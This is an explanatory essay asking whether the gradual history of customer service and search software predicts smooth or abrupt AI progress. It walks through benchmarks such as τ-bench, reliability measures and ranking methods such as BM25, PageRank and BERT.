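# Whether gradual progress in software automation predicts how AI capabilities will develop

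## What the question is and the terms it needs

Customer service software answers questions from a company's customers, and search software finds documents or facts in a large collection. Over about sixty years, both moved from programs that followed hand-written rules to conversational systems that compose answers in ordinary language. The change looked gradual to many users. Search results got somewhat better each year, and the chat windows on company websites could handle a little more of what people typed. Some people infer from this history that artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole will also improve step by step, so nobody needs to plan for sudden leaps.

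The inference has the advantage of needing no theory of how AI works. Its weakness is that "step by step" and "improve" can each mean several things, and a person who accepts the forecast in one sense may have no reason to accept it in another.

### The kinds of program involved

A rule-based program follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. A customer service program, for example, might send a password reset link in reply to any message containing "forgot" and "password". A customer who writes "I'm locked out" gets nothing useful until somebody adds a rule for that phrase.

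Developers make a trained model differently. They collect examples, say a hundred thousand old messages with the department that dealt with each, and run a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody has to write the rule about being locked out. Most current models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes as layers of connected units, where each connection has a strength, or "weight". When the network makes a mistake during training, the procedure changes the weights to improve performance. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no programmer specified either.

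A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its developers first train it on a large body of general writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A single model can summarise a contract, translate a letter and write computer code. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. For example, an agent handling a refund request looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy and issues the refund, whereas an ordinary chatbot explains how to claim it.

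The sixty-year record covers several kinds of program, while the forecast mostly concerns language models and agents. Improvement continued through at least one complete change of method, which is some reason to expect it to continue through another. But because the record covers a succession of methods, it is weaker evidence about any one of them than sixty years of a single method would be.

The best AI systems of late 2026 can do much harder work than resetting passwords. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof fills about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics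 endorsed it the next day. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

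### Direction, smoothness and pace

The forecast can include three claims. The first, about direction, is that progress will continue. The second, about smoothness, is that there will be no discontinuity, meaning no single step that brings as much progress as many years at the earlier rate would have. The third, about pace, is that the future rate of progress will resemble the past rate.

Direction is the easiest of these to defend, but even it is not certain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI research has already gone through "winters", periods when advances became rare. They think another is plausible and say it could be brought on by a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation.

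*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2019) gives a useful definition of smoothness. Barnett calls the development of powerful AI continuous if it roughly follows the path expected from past progress, so that no single project jumps far ahead of everything before it. Barnett's example is the GAN, a type of image generator. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of human faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. No project leapt far ahead of the others, because each paper made minor improvements on the previous one and used more computing power. The change was continuous by Barnett's definition, even though four years is a short time for so much progress.

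Something similar seems to hold among the leading AI companies. Sarma and colleagues count four that released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025, each briefly taking top positions on capability tests before the next overtook it. That fits a field in which no company suddenly pulls far ahead, though rankings don't show how large the steps between the models were.

The claim about pace is the most demanding, because it requires whatever produced the old rate to keep producing it. Bengio and colleagues report that the sources of progress have already shifted. Until about the start of 2025, most gains came from larger models and from more data and computing power in initial training. Since then, more of the gains have come from later training and from extra computation when models are used. The rate might stay the same through such a shift, but this needs an argument beyond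 extending the old trend. For the years to 2030, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which range from stagnation to acceleration. Stagnation would falsify the claim about direction, and acceleration would falsify the claim about pace. Either could happen without a jump in capabilities.

An invented example shows how the claims differ. Suppose four programs take the same test of 1,000 customer requests once a year. The table gives the number of requests each program completes.

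| Year | Adds two a year | Doubles every year | Doubles, then speeds up | Jumps once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 48 | 60 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | 192 | 62 |
| 6 | 14 | 128 | 960 | 64 |

Only the program in the right-hand column has a discontinuity. Between years 3 and 4 it gains 52 requests, which would have taken 26 years at its earlier rate of two a year. The program that doubles every year is smooth, since each score is what a forecaster would predict from the earlier ones. In year 6 it still fails 87% of the requests, but if the doubling continues, it will complete the whole test before year 9. A customer who tried it in year 6 and came back three years later would probably call the improvement a breakthrough, although the rate of doubling never changed.

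The program that speeds up multiplies its score by three in year 4, by four in year 5 and by five in year 6. At the earlier rate of one doubling a year, those steps equal about 1.6, 2 and 2.3 years of progress, so progress stays smooth, with no large jump. But a forecaster who extended the doubling from year 3 would have badly underestimated the pace, predicting a score of 128 for year 6 when the program scores 960.

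The first four rows matter most for predicting from history. Through year 3, the program that adds two a year has the same record as the one that jumps, and the program that keeps doubling has the same record as the one that speeds up. All four records are smooth up to that point, so the scores alone can't show which program in each pair a forecaster is looking at. The forecaster also needs to know what drives the scores, or how often similar series have broken from their trend.

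People who write about the future of AI have for years confused smooth progress with slow progress when debating "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the use of "slow" to mean smooth, since smooth progress may well take less calendar time than the abrupt kind because each improvement in AI feeds into the work on the next. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson uses "takeoff" for the passage from AI that could perform 20% of tasks to AI that could perform all of them. Assuming no sudden kinks, he gave about a 15% probability that this would take less than a year and about 60% that it would take less than five. These are one researcher's judgments, but it is consistent to expect both a smooth curve and a very short transition.

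Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what is measured. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises an exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects abrupt change from AI, objects that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which quantity to plot. The objection has some force against calling the customer service and search records gradual, since anyone who does so now has to name the quantity that rose gradually.

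### Capability, product and adoption

There are three common candidates for that quantity. Capability is what a system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Product quality is how well the product people use does its job. Adoption is how much people and organisations use it in real work.

Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, contains questions on subjects from chemistry to law. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart and need a harder one. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, then co-wrote a replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. When that exam was released in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. By early 2026 the top score was 44.7%, and newer models have since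 scored well above that.

Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A long record of capability therefore has to combine results from several benchmarks, and there is no obvious way to convert a score on one into a score on the next. Better tests have not solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

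A model can score high on a capability test without being useful as a product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of a model that passes the bar exam, and notes that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. To evaluate products, Narayanan recommends uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without a tool. Kelly Hong tried a more direct check for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the group's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models that rank highest on its capabilities index. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result is evidence against treating a capability score as a measure of usefulness.

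Measuring adoption requires another kind of evidence, such as surveys and economic statistics, and different measures can produce different curves. Narayanan cites US figures that put generative AI use at 40% of adults but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Counting users therefore makes adoption look much further along than counting hours does.

Each of these quantities can change without the others changing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Models that work through a problem at length before answering had been on sale for nearly a year, but hardly anyone used them. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically switched to such a model when a question needed one, and use rose dramatically. The capability already existed, but adoption rose only after the product changed. The speed of adoption also varies widely. Sarma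 and colleagues compare ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within two months of its launch, with the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains trailed the first use of electric power by two to four decades.

Forecasts differ for the same reason. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to use such machines, was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, since researchers give quite different answers to similar questions. Still, as Sarma and colleagues observe, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

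This matters for the inference from customer service and search because users remember products and adoption, while the forecast is about capability. A company can release a large technical gain in small portions over several years, so that users see gradual improvement after a sudden advance. It can also change its product suddenly when the underlying ability has hardly moved, as OpenAI did with its switch. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to be slow and gradual, but they say explicitly that this does not depend on slow progress in capability. In their view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their position. By the same reasoning, decades of gradual change in what customers saw would be compatible with either gradual or quite abrupt progress in the underlying technology.

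## How customer service software developed

Suppose a customer sends a shop the message "My parcel has not come, send another." A competent clerk would find the order, check where the parcel is, look up the shop's policy, and then send a replacement or explain why not. Since the 1960s, programs have handled messages like this in at least five ways. Some improved on the previous method and others replaced it entirely, and customers could rarely tell which had happened.

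### One request, five kinds of program

ELIZA, written by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT (1966), used pattern matching, as many later chatbots did. It looked for keywords in a typed sentence, split the sentence around the highest-ranked one, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. Weizenbaum wrote every keyword and reply pattern by hand. He did not design ELIZA for shops, and his best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a customer's message began "My parcel has not come," that script would have answered with something like "Your parcel has not come" and ignored the rest, because once ELIZA had found a keyword it discarded everything after the next comma. This method was enough to imitate a therapist, who can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the subject, but a shop has to look up the customer's order, and ELIZA had no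 order records to search.

Telephone menus, which spread through call centres in the 1980s and 1990s, took input as key presses rather than language. A customer presses 2 for deliveries and 3 for missing parcels, then types in an order number. The system reads out the parcel's status or puts the call in a queue for a clerk. The company has to design the options and connect them to its records, and the caller has to work out which option fits the problem. This was a step back from ELIZA in language processing, but menus were far more useful to businesses because they could access real data. Menus fail when a problem fits no option, or fits two. Communications of the ACM's *Automating Call Centers with AI* gives the example of a new refrigerator that works but has arrived without its freezer flap. A caller with that problem usually presses the key for "everything else".

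In the 1990s, researchers at AT&T built a system that asked callers "How may I help you?" and let them answer in their own words. They collected about 10,000 real calls and labelled them by the kind of request. The program learned from these calls which phrases went with which kind of request. If 95 of every 100 past callers who said "has not come" wanted the deliveries desk, those words are strong evidence that the next caller who says them wants it too. A few telling phrases were enough, so the program could cope with mishearing the rest. When the evidence was weak, it could ask again or pass the call to a person. Our customer would reach the right desk without listening to a menu, but a clerk would have to do everything after that. Adding a new kind of request meant collecting and labelling more calls.

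The next kind of program kept the classifier and added a memory. Its builders list the "intents" a customer may have and, for each one, the "slots", or facts the program needs before it can act. For our message, the intent might be "replace missing parcel", with slots for the order number and the delivery address. The program keeps a record of the facts collected so far, called the dialogue state, and prompts the customer for any that are missing. If the customer gives an address and then says "actually, send it to my office", the program has to replace the address but keep the order number. Researchers at Xerox built a similar program for booking travel in the 1970s. The design became common in commercial chatbots in the 2010s, when trained classifiers were good enough to recognise the intents.

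The list of intents was the weak point. A customer might write, "Tracking says delivered, but the box was empty." This did not quite fit an intent for missing parcels or one for damaged parcels. Unless the builders had planned for this case, the program assigned the message to the wrong intent or sent an apology saying it had not understood.

In the most recent kind of customer service software, a language model takes over the classifying, the slot filling and the script. The developers give it the shop's policy in ordinary prose, help documents to search, and tools, which are functions that look up an order or create a shipment. The agent asks our customer for the order number, looks it up and finds that the courier scanned the parcel yesterday. The policy allows a replacement only after five days without a scan, so the agent explains this and tells the customer when to write again. Nobody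 had to write a branch for that situation or label examples of it, although the model's makers had to pretrain it first.

Agents also fail differently. An agent can pick the wrong order, misread the policy or offer something the shop doesn't provide, even if it handled the same message correctly before. A company can be liable for wrong information whatever kind of program supplied it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, according to Communications of the ACM.

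Slot filling refined call routing, since builders kept the classifier and added to it. The other steps look more like replacements. Menus did away with ELIZA's typed language, AT&T's system learned from calls what menu designers had specified by hand, and language models replaced almost everything except the connections to the company's records. A forecaster in 2019 who extrapolated from the accuracy of intent classifiers would have been relying on the record of a method that was about to be replaced.

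Customers with easy requests may have noticed little of this change. Liz Miller, an industry analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM, says AI now handles password resets, balance checks and appointments well in call centres. Older programs could already do much of that work.

### How τ-bench scores a whole request

No test covers all five kinds of program. Developers scored call routing by the share of calls that reached the right desk, and slot filling by the share of slots with the right value. These scores can't be converted into each other, and neither measures how many customers got what they needed.

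In June 2024, Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, released *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well language-model agents handle whole customer requests. It simulates two businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. Davis will choose whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The agent has to notice the rule, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell Davis both amounts, and process the return.

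At the end of the conversation, a program checks that the shop's database matches the single correct final state and that the agent's messages contain the required information, here the two amounts. The agent passes only if both are right. This check is objective, takes little effort to run, and lets the agent phrase things however it likes. But it misses some errors, so an agent that makes the correct return still passes if it broke the policy by not first asking the customer to confirm.

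Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent gets the same request right every time. Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, they run each task n times and count the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, and pass^2 for that task is 62%.

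Two hypothetical agents both have an average success rate of 80%. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half.

| Attempts that must all succeed (k) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 4 | 41% | 56% |
| 8 | 17% | 51% |

For Agent A, pass^8 is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. For Agent B, it is half of 1 plus half of 0.6 to the eighth power, or about 51%. Once a company had found out which half of its work Agent B handles reliably, it could hand over that half entirely and keep people on the rest. With Agent A, it would have to check everything. Programmers often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and both agents score above 99.9% on pass@8. That measure is sensible when a test can pick out the one working program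 from eight, but an agent helping a customer with a missing parcel gets only one attempt.

In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with 61.2% on the shop's tasks and 35.2% on the airline's. Its pass^8 on the shop's tasks was just under 25%. If it had succeeded 61.2% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it was more like Agent B, reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

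Yao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without giving it the policy. Its score fell by only 4.4 points at the shop but by 22.4 at the airline, whose rules are much less intuitive. Much of the early success at the shop therefore came from common sense about how shops work rather than from reading the rules.

### From 49% to 98% in nine months

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) added a telephone company. The simulated customer also has tools, on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. A typical fault is a phone with no mobile data because airplane mode is on. The agent can't switch that off itself, so it has to get the customer to do it and then check whether the data works. Barres and colleagues combined small faults like this into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. At the benchmark's release, GPT-4.1 solved 34%, o4-mini 42% and Claude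 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Success was around 20 percentage points higher when the agent controlled the phone itself, which suggests that guiding the customer was a large part of the difficulty.

In less than nine months, the best agents went from failing about half of the telecom tasks to failing about one in fifty. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists a run that Sierra submitted on 2 March 2026, in which Qwen3.5-397B solved 97.8% of them. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent tester of AI models, is 99.1%.

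Some of the scores on such leaderboards are badly wrong, mainly those of small models. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), which translated the tests into Japanese, found that the scoring program treated an agent's empty or malformed replies as equipment failures. The program retried them and, if they persisted, left those attempts out of the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 98.7% on telecom under this rule but 52.0% when such replies counted as failures. The strongest models' scores hardly changed, with GLM-5.2 falling from 98.8% to 98.2%. The rise in the top scores therefore seems real, but the uncorrected scores would badly mislead anyone studying how cheaply or how soon small models caught up.

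Other errors lower scores. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the shop and airline tasks were impossible to solve or had an answer that depended on chance. For example, the customer's instructions might not specify which of several payment cards to use, even though the scoring accepted only one. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. Such tasks limit how high scores can go, and a forecaster who didn't know about them could mistake that limit for a slowdown in AI. Leaked test tasks raise scores. In December 2025 the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, removed one agent's results because the agent's example file contained tasks from the test.

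In Sierra's earlier tests, the agent was given the whole policy and a full list of tools. Sierra's next test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), simulated a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The documents also mention 51 tools that the agent can use only after discovering them. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. The best model solved 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt. Even when each agent was given exactly the documents it needed, the best score was only 39.7%. Agents struggled both to find the right documents and to work out how the rules combined.

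According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the best score was 25.5% in early March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised it to 37.4% within months. GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many searches per task as the earlier leader, GPT-5.2, but targeted them better. Sierra had also changed the set-up somewhat for the later result, letting each model choose its own search method and use its maximum reasoning effort. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same bank, with a score of 51.3%.

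Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 release that included the bank, also tested voice agents, which did worse than text agents. Text agents that reasoned before replying solved about 85% of the tasks, and those that didn't solved about 54%. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% on clean audio, and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise, interruptions and a poor line. Often the agent misheard a name or an email address, failed to identify the caller and could do nothing after that. By May, Barres reported that voice agents had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text agents in about eight months. How well customer service AI performed that spring therefore depended on the channel and on how long the customer would wait for a reply.

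### Agents that build agents

Each of the five methods needed people to write rules, draw menus, label calls, define slots, or assemble policies and tools. In September 2026 Sierra published *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI can do that work. It gives a coding agent what a contractor would receive from a new client: handbooks, old support chats, spreadsheets, call recordings, access to the company's systems and a limit on running costs. Some tasks also include a simulated client who knows requirements missing from the files. The coding agent has eight hours to build a customer service agent, which then has to serve simulated customers.

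The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the time, while agents that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2% of the time. The comparison favors the expert, who helped write the benchmark and already knew the requirements that the coding agent had to discover. Claude Opus 5's average is also low partly because 35 of the 53 tasks are in the bank, where its agents passed only 5.9% of the time, compared with 72.8% in the shop. If the four businesses counted equally, its score would be about 46%.

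The coding agents mostly failed at finding out what the client wanted. They searched the files by keyword and read few of them. Only 0.3% of their actions were messages to the client, even though builds where the agent asked at least four questions scored 0.50 on average and builds where it asked none scored 0.16. The agents nearly always chose the same simple design, a single model calling tools in a loop.

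When Shi and colleagues added a one-line hint to sort requests by intent and review each tool call, a builder's score on the telecom tasks rose from 31% to 67%. AT&T's system sorted by intent in the 1990s, so the supposedly replaced method was still useful.

### Why the scores don't form one series

The table lists the best scores on the tests above. For the shop and the airline, the later scores are the best among 11 models that Yano and colleagues rescored, and they reflect corrections made to the tasks since 2024.

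| Test and release date | Best score at release | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, June 2024 | 61.2% | 88.9% |
| Airline, June 2024 | 35.2% | 87.3% |
| Telecom, June 2025 | 49% | 99.1% |
| Bank, March 2026 | 25.5% | 37.4% (Sierra), 51.3% (Artificial Analysis) |
| Building an agent, September 2026 | 23.9% | none yet |

The best score on the newest test was 61% in 2024, on the shop test, and 49% in June 2025. It reached 98% by early March 2026, fell to 25.5% later that month and fell again in September. The drops came from changes to the test, not from worse agents. Researchers often changed the test because the old one was saturated, as MMLU was. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom test with the bank test in its Intelligence Index, a widely used average of several benchmarks. An August update by Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced corrected bank tasks and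 a better grading procedure, which raised some scores slightly although the models had not changed. Version 4.3 of the index replaced the bank test with a test of office software.

Scores from AI models that took more than one test could be used to link the tests, but they don't show how many points on the banking tasks equal one point on telecom. In March 2026 the leading models scored above 80% on the older tasks and at most 25.5% on the banking tasks, so those two scores might be treated as the same level of ability. But going from 97% to 98% on telecom might take as much improvement as going from 25% to 40% on banking, or much less. Converting between the two requires a model of task difficulty, and much of the forecast would then depend on that model.

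Test scores are also subject to a selection effect. Researchers publish a new test when current agents fail it and retire it when agents pass it. Scores on every test therefore start low, and tests that stay in use long enough to become famous tend to show a steep rise. The low first score on the banking test is not evidence that progress slowed in March 2026. The rise in telecom scores is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because researchers had picked tasks that were hard for mid-2025 models but turned out not to be far beyond them.

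We can't tell from the record whether the rise on telecom was a discontinuity, because the telecom test has no scores from before June 2025 and so no earlier rate to compare with. The rise from 49% to 98% might be a break in the trend, or it might be steady progress across a narrow range of difficulty. The longest of these series covers less than two and a half years of a sixty-year history, and that whole period falls within the era of the newest method.

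### Reliability rose less than accuracy

An agent's average success rate can also improve while the experience of using it hardly changes, if users still can't predict whether a particular request will succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this at Princeton with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. Each model did each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

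They calculated three scores from these runs and averaged them into an overall reliability score. Consistency is high when repeated runs go the same way, robustness is high when rewording and tool failures do little harm, and predictability is high when the agent's confidence matches its results. They report safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster.

The formula for consistent outcomes is meant to make reliability independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. In the earlier example, Agent A would score 0.36 and Agent B 0.52, although their accuracy is the same.

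Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Models became noticeably better at judging their own chances of success overall. But they still often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and many still did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task.

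How strongly the data support the headline finding depends on the scale. On the researchers' leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, accuracy ranges from 32.1% to 83.1% across 13 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.68 to 0.88. Part of that contrast comes from how the scores are calculated. Robustness was above 0.9 for nearly every agent, even weak ones, so it had little room to rise. The least accurate agent scored 0.69 for consistent outcomes largely because it failed consistently. More than four fifths of the difference in reliability between the most and the least accurate agent comes from predictability.

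The finding is more convincing in a narrower form. Even the most accurate agent scored 0.77 for consistent outcomes, and several agents with an accuracy of 65% to 75% scored between 0.3 and 0.6. (The researchers corrected an error in this calculation after an early version of the paper, so the exact values may shift.)

Sierra's bank gives some evidence in the other direction. The best first-attempt score rose from 25.5% to 37.4%, while pass^4 rose from 9.3% to 20.6%. Pass^4 therefore went from 36% to 55% of the first-attempt score, so on this measure reliability improved faster than accuracy. This comparison rests on two models and a changed set-up, and is much weaker evidence than results from 15 models on two benchmarks. Still, whether reliability is lagging depends partly on how it is defined. Rabanser and colleagues' practical point holds under either definition: an agent that succeeds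 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can help a clerk who checks its work, but may be unacceptable on its own.

### What companies report

Companies usually report a resolution rate for their own systems, which is the share of conversations the software finishes without a human agent. Each company decides what counts. Klarna, a payments company, announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, but an assistant can handle a chat without resolving it. Intercom, which sells a service agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer says so or leaves without asking for more help, so its count includes people who gave up.

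Predictions from vendors need the same care. Matthias Goehler, a technology executive at the customer service company Zendesk, told Communications of the ACM that he expected 80% automation within a year or two for written channels and within about three to five years for voice. Zendesk sells software that would replace this human work, and his figures are a forecast, not a measurement of what the software resolves today.

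Even an accurately measured resolution rate can rise without any improvement in the software if the company changes which cases the software handles. Suppose an agent resolves 90% of questions about deliveries and 30% of disputes about refunds. If the company sends it equal numbers of each, its rate is 60%. If the company then sends most disputes straight to a person, so that deliveries make up 80% of the agent's work, the rate rises 18 points to 78%.

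## How search software developed

Search has a more consistent record of test scores than customer service, where researchers changed the tests so often that the scores don't form one series. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested ranking programs on fixed collections of documents and queries, some of which stayed in use for more than a decade. The scores show that search in published research did not improve as steadily as users remember. Scores on the older collections showed no upward trend between 1998 and 2018. In January 2019, a single method raised the best score on a newer collection by 27% within a week.

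### Matching and weighting words

The first computerised searches copied what libraries already did. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) recounts that trained indexers gave each document a few subject terms from a fixed list, and a program returned every document whose terms matched the request, in no particular order. In 1960 Maron and Kuhns proposed ranking the documents by how likely each was to satisfy the request. The idea that a program could take its terms straight from the text was resisted for a long time, even after Gerard Salton reported in 1972 that his program SMART, which did this, got better results on medical articles than human indexing.

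BM25, a formula from 1994, is still the starting point of many ranking programs. It gives a page points for each query word that the page contains. Rare words earn more than common ones, each repetition of a word earns less than the one before, and a mention on a long page earns less than a mention on a short one. For a query q and a page d, the score is a sum over the words they share:

BM25(q, d) = Σ log[(N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)] × tf × (k₁ + 1) / [tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × l / L)]

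N is the number of pages in the collection, df is the number of pages that contain the word, and tf is how often the word occurs on this page. l is the length of this page, and L is the average page length. The developer chooses k₁, which controls how quickly repeated uses of the word stop raising the page's score, and b, which controls the penalty for length.

Suppose someone whose parcel is stuck at the border searches 10,000 pages for "parcel customs". "Parcel" appears on 1,000 of the pages and "customs" on only 50, so the logarithm gives them weights of about 2.2 and 5.3. With k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75, four pages score as follows.

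| Page | Uses of "parcel" | Uses of "customs" | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | average | 4.3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | average | 7.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | twice the average | 5.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | average | 0 |

Page A scores only about twice as much for ten mentions of "parcel" as it would for one, and it ranks below page B. But if page D is a guide called "What to do when border officers hold your package", the most useful of the four pages ranks last. Lin and colleagues describe this as the central weakness of word matching. A search for "tragic love story" will not find Shakespeare's "star-crossed lovers".

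Researchers addressed the problem by expanding the query. The program runs the search once, treats the top results as relevant, adds some of their characteristic words to the query and searches again. If page B often uses the word "package", the second search may find page D. This works fairly well, though the program is still matching words, and the added words are only guesses. Google's search also began with plain word matching. According to Google's *How AI powers great search results*, someone who typed "pziza" in the early days would probably have had to correct the spelling and search again.

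### Links and clicks

Anybody can repeat "customs" fifty times on a web page, so word counts say little about whether the page deserves trust. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, used the links between pages as additional evidence. Their measure, PageRank, counts a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves have a high score:

PageRank(p) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ PageRank(q) / links(q)

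The sum covers every page q that links to p, and links(q) is the number of links on q. N is again the number of pages, and d is usually 0.85. The score equals the share of time an imaginary reader would spend on p if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

In a web of three pages, a courier links to a blog and to the customs office, the blog links to the customs office, and the customs office links to the courier. The customs office scores 0.40, the courier 0.39 and the blog 0.21. The courier and the blog each have one incoming link, but the courier scores higher because its link comes from the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else, while the courier's contribution is split between the blog and the customs office.

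PageRank doesn't depend on the query, so a search engine has to combine it with a score that does, such as BM25. Early engineers set the balance by hand. From the late 1980s researchers worked on programs that learn from examples how to combine such scores, which is called learning to rank. Developers describe each page by a list of numbers, such as its BM25 scores for the title and the text, its PageRank and a spam score. They train a program on pages that people have judged relevant or irrelevant to a query. Lin and colleagues say a working search engine can use hundreds of these numbers.

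Large search companies could also learn from clicks. Clicks are imperfect evidence of what users prefer, since people tend to click whatever is at the top. But a user who skips two results and clicks the next probably prefers it to the two above, and developers can train the program to rank that page higher. Better results attract more users, who leave more clicks, so a company with many users can keep improving its results without a new idea. University researchers mostly had no access to this data, so their published scores mostly come from systems built without it.

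### Language models that read the query and the page

Neural networks could remove the need for exact matches because they represent words as lists of numbers, and training gives "parcel" and "package" similar lists. Google began using learned systems of this general kind in 2015 with RankBrain, which Search Engine Journal calls Google's first AI system in search. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search uses AI* dates a second system, neural matching, to 2018 and gives the example of the query "tie my laces", which Google could now connect with shoes.

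In October 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that its researchers hadn't built for search. They pretrained the network on a large body of general text by removing words and having it fill them in. Other developers could then train it a little further for their own tasks.

For ranking, BM25 first picks perhaps a thousand candidate passages, because running a large network on every page of a collection would take far too long. The program then feeds the query and each candidate together to BERT, which estimates the probability that the passage is relevant, and ranks the passages by that probability. Because BERT processes both texts together, it can give page D a high score even though the page shares no word with "parcel customs", if page D is among the candidates.

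Microsoft put large models of this family into its search engine, Bing, in April 2019. Google announced in October 2019 that it used BERT to rank results and to pick the short extracts it shows above them.

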